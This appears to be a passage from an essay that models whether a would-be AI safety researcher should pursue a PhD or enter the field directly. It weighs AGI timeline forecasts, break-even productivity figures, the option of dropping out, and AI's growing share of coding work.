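Forecasts made in 2026 differ by almost two decades. As of July, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system, based on about 1,900 forecasters, was October 2032. The question requires a single system that can, among other things, pass for human in a long conversation and assemble a model car. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median of 2050 from a panel of experts, who were asked in April and May when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

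If AGI arrives in October 2032, five years after our student starts, a six-year PhD would still be unfinished, so no later gain in productivity could make up for the delay. After a four-year PhD, the student would have one year left and would need to be 2.8 times as productive to break even. If AGI arrives in autumn 2050, the student would need to be only about 1.2 times as productive after a six-year PhD, or 1.1 times after a four-year one.

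Planning around one of these dates as if it were certain would be a mistake, because a median of October 2032 leaves a 50% chance that AGI comes later, perhaps much later. The possible gain from a PhD is also much larger than the possible loss. A student whose productivity doubles after a six-year PhD does 2.5 fewer units of work than they would without it if AGI arrives in October 2032, but 13.8 more if it arrives in autumn 2050. If those were the only two possible dates, the PhD would be the better choice as long as the later one had at least a 15% chance.

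That calculation treats the same amount of safety work as equally valuable whether AGI comes early or late. If the work is three times as valuable when AGI comes early, because fewer people have had time to do any, the later date has to be more likely for a PhD to be worth starting.

| Productivity after the PhD | Chance of 2050 needed, equal value | Chance needed, early work worth triple |
|---|---|---|
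| 1.5 times | 32% | 59% |
| 2 times | 15% | 35% |
| 3 times | 8% | 20% |

These figures favour the PhD because they assume that its benefit lasts until 2050. But people who go straight to work also learn, and some will end up leading research. If the graduate is twice as productive for ten years before the other person catches up, the 15% rises to 27%. If catching up takes only five years, it rises to 58%. The argument therefore depends at least as much on how long the advantage of a PhD lasts as on when AGI arrives, and 80,000 Hours has published no estimate of the size or duration of that advantage.

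Todd thought the date when AI could do AI research by itself might be more useful for planning than the date of AGI, because progress could then speed up sharply. Each company might be able to run the equivalent of 10 million researchers. He told 80,000 Hours that several forecasters whose records he respected gave automated AI research a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic gave it a 60% chance by the end of 2028. If Clark is right, our student will probably have only about a year before AI research changes completely, and even the person who goes straight to work will barely have started. Clark and his colleagues can see how much AI is helping with their own research, but Todd thought they might be underestimating the bottlenecks.

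### How the student's circumstances change the answer

The model sets the rate of useful work during the PhD at 0.3, which could easily be wrong. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German PhD in technical AI safety, argues that the rate is usually low because academics have little computing power and often can't examine the inside of the most advanced models. It adds that they are too far from AI companies to know which problems are urgent, so they can spend years on one that doesn't matter, and that most papers never influence anyone who builds AI. A reply below the post argues that computing power matters only moderately, because academics can often test an idea on a small model, and they can study a network's internal workings or create tests of its abilities without training a very large one.

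A student in a good safety group might therefore do much better than 0.3. At 0.6, a six-year PhD that doubles productivity breaks even after 7.4 years instead of 9.2. Above 0.8, the student would be ahead even if AGI came in October 2032, because someone who skips the PhD spends the first year finding a job. Students who can start safety research immediately have a much stronger case for the degree than those who follow Leike's old plan of leaving safety until the last year or two.

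The model also assumes that the direct entrant gets a job after a year. If that takes three years, the break-even point for the same PhD falls to 7.2 years. Many people never get an offer, and *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* accepts that the degree can be reasonable for someone who has tried and failed to join a safety organisation. A commenter goes further and tells people who want to do research to take a PhD if they can get one, because it is the easiest source of research funding for anyone without one.

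The model may also overrate the direct route because a safety organisation that turns our student down will probably hire someone else who cares about safety and is nearly as good. A university might have given the PhD place to someone with no interest in safety, so accepting it may add a researcher to the field. This argument is strongest where many good applicants compete for each job, and much weaker where the job would otherwise have stayed empty, as Ziegler believed his would have.

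Leaving early makes a PhD less risky. Suppose our student leaves after two years, finds a job straight away, and AGI arrives in October 2032. The student would have done 3.6 units of work, compared with 4 for the direct entrant, a loss of 0.4 units rather than 2.5. If finding the job takes another year, the loss is 1.4 units. It may also be easier to leave a PhD on learning that AI is coming sooner than expected than to start one after several years of work on learning that it is coming later.

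But leaving may be harder than Hilton suggested. The former student in Germany thinks far more people should quit, but says that many don't because quitting feels like failing or letting people down. Before starting the PhD, this student had planned to reassess it later, and left after finding that they were unhappy and getting little done. A student who wants to rely on this option should probably also plan a reassessment, and write down in advance what would make them leave. Otherwise they may keep waiting for clearer evidence until there is no time left to do anything else.

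### When the work matters most

The model weights every year before AGI equally, although Amodei thought some of the hardest problems might have to wait for the last couple of years. If the last two years count three times as much as the others, a six-year PhD that doubles productivity breaks even after about 7.4 years instead of 9.2, because the graduate is more productive when the work counts most. But if AGI arrives in October 2032, those two years are the fourth and fifth of our student's degree, and the loss grows from 2.5 units to 5.3.

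The model also assigns no value to work done after AGI arrives. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd said that people who care about their social impact mostly care about the transition, and that if it goes well, "then we can chill, hopefully". Others might expect people to make some of the most important decisions after AGI arrives, such as what to let AI systems do and who controls them, so a researcher who graduates in 2033 could still be useful. Counting post-AGI work as worth one full year has the same effect in the model as delaying AGI by a year. The value should be small if AI systems are doing nearly all the research by then, and larger if people still have to check it.

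The field as a whole needs people on both routes. It might lack experienced research leads in the late 2030s if everyone went straight to work, and it would have few new people working on the problem in 2030 if everyone did a PhD. The faster the field grows, the more newcomers need supervision. If it grew 30–40% a year, it would be five to seven and a half times as large by the time a six-year student graduated. That growth makes one more researcher less valuable but could make a good research lead more valuable, especially as Hilton already saw a shortage of people to manage others.

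In 2017 it made sense to want more people working on the fast scenario. The staff of 80,000 Hours now think AGI could well come within ten years and are encouraging people to move within months. If readers follow that advice, people who train for the 2030s could become scarce. Todd's suggestion that younger people plan for the medium scenario would help, but nobody publishes how many people are preparing for each scenario, so students can't tell which one the field is neglecting.

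### AI now writes most of the code at one laboratory

In 2018, engineering was the fastest way into AI safety work without a PhD, but AI now does much of the programming. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude, its AI model, wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself and sells Claude to programmers. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean that Claude did 80% of the engineering, because somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code and find out why an experiment went wrong.

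Todd argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. Engineers tell their AI agents what to do and review the results, so each engineer becomes something like a manager of ten agents. They feel busier than before, and their bottleneck is reviewing so much code. He compared them to radiologists. AI is good at reading scans, but radiologists spend only about a third of their time on that, and their pay and employment have gone up. In the SuperDataScience interview he added that little time might pass between the automation of machine learning engineering and the automation of everything else. If so, engineers might not need to change careers until nearly everything else is automated too.

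That is encouraging for people who are already good engineers, but less so for beginners. Todd expected many organisations to have more managers and fewer junior workers. In 2018, a newcomer like Ziegler could be useful by implementing other people's ideas while learning from experienced colleagues. If agents do that work, a safety team has less reason to hire someone who can do only that. The usual test, reimplementing a published algorithm, is also worth less now that an applicant can ask an AI agent to write most of the code. Employers will probably want to see how candidates find errors in the code and choose what to test next.

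This seems to favour the PhD. Of the skills on Olsson's list, AI has mainly made software engineering and implementation easier. If a team can run ten times as many experiments, choosing good ones and noticing when a result is wrong matter more. The former student in Germany, who opposes most PhDs, agrees that the freedom to pursue one's own ideas and watch them fail is a good way to develop research taste.

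However, AI may also make research taste quicker to learn outside a PhD. If taste comes from finishing projects, as Olah thought, someone with agents to do the programming can finish more of them in a year, whether in a job, a fellowship or a university. The gain is smaller if experiments are slow, or if the person mainly needs an experienced researcher to criticise their ideas. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* warns that students often get only one meeting a week with their supervisor, who may not be an expert on their topic. An industry job with more frequent feedback could then teach them more, if they could get one.

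AI may not stay bad at choosing research questions. Todd pointed out to 80,000 Hours that AI's abilities on many measures are growing two- to eightfold each year. At the top of that range, a system that can do 0.5% of a job in one year can do 4% the next year, 32% the year after, and nearly all of it in the fourth. This is a simple extrapolation, and the last parts of a job may be much harder than the rest. But four years is shorter than most PhDs, so a skill AI barely has when someone enrols could be largely automated before they graduate.

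On SuperDataScience, Todd said that "there isn't really solid ground" for AI engineers who wanted a secure career, and that they should keep moving to whatever is holding up progress. PhD students can do that if their supervisor lets them change topic, and learning to judge research should help them choose the next one. But some universities hire students for a particular project that a professor has a grant for. These students have little of the freedom that makes a PhD worth having, and may be committed for several years to a question that an AI system can answer before they finish their thesis.
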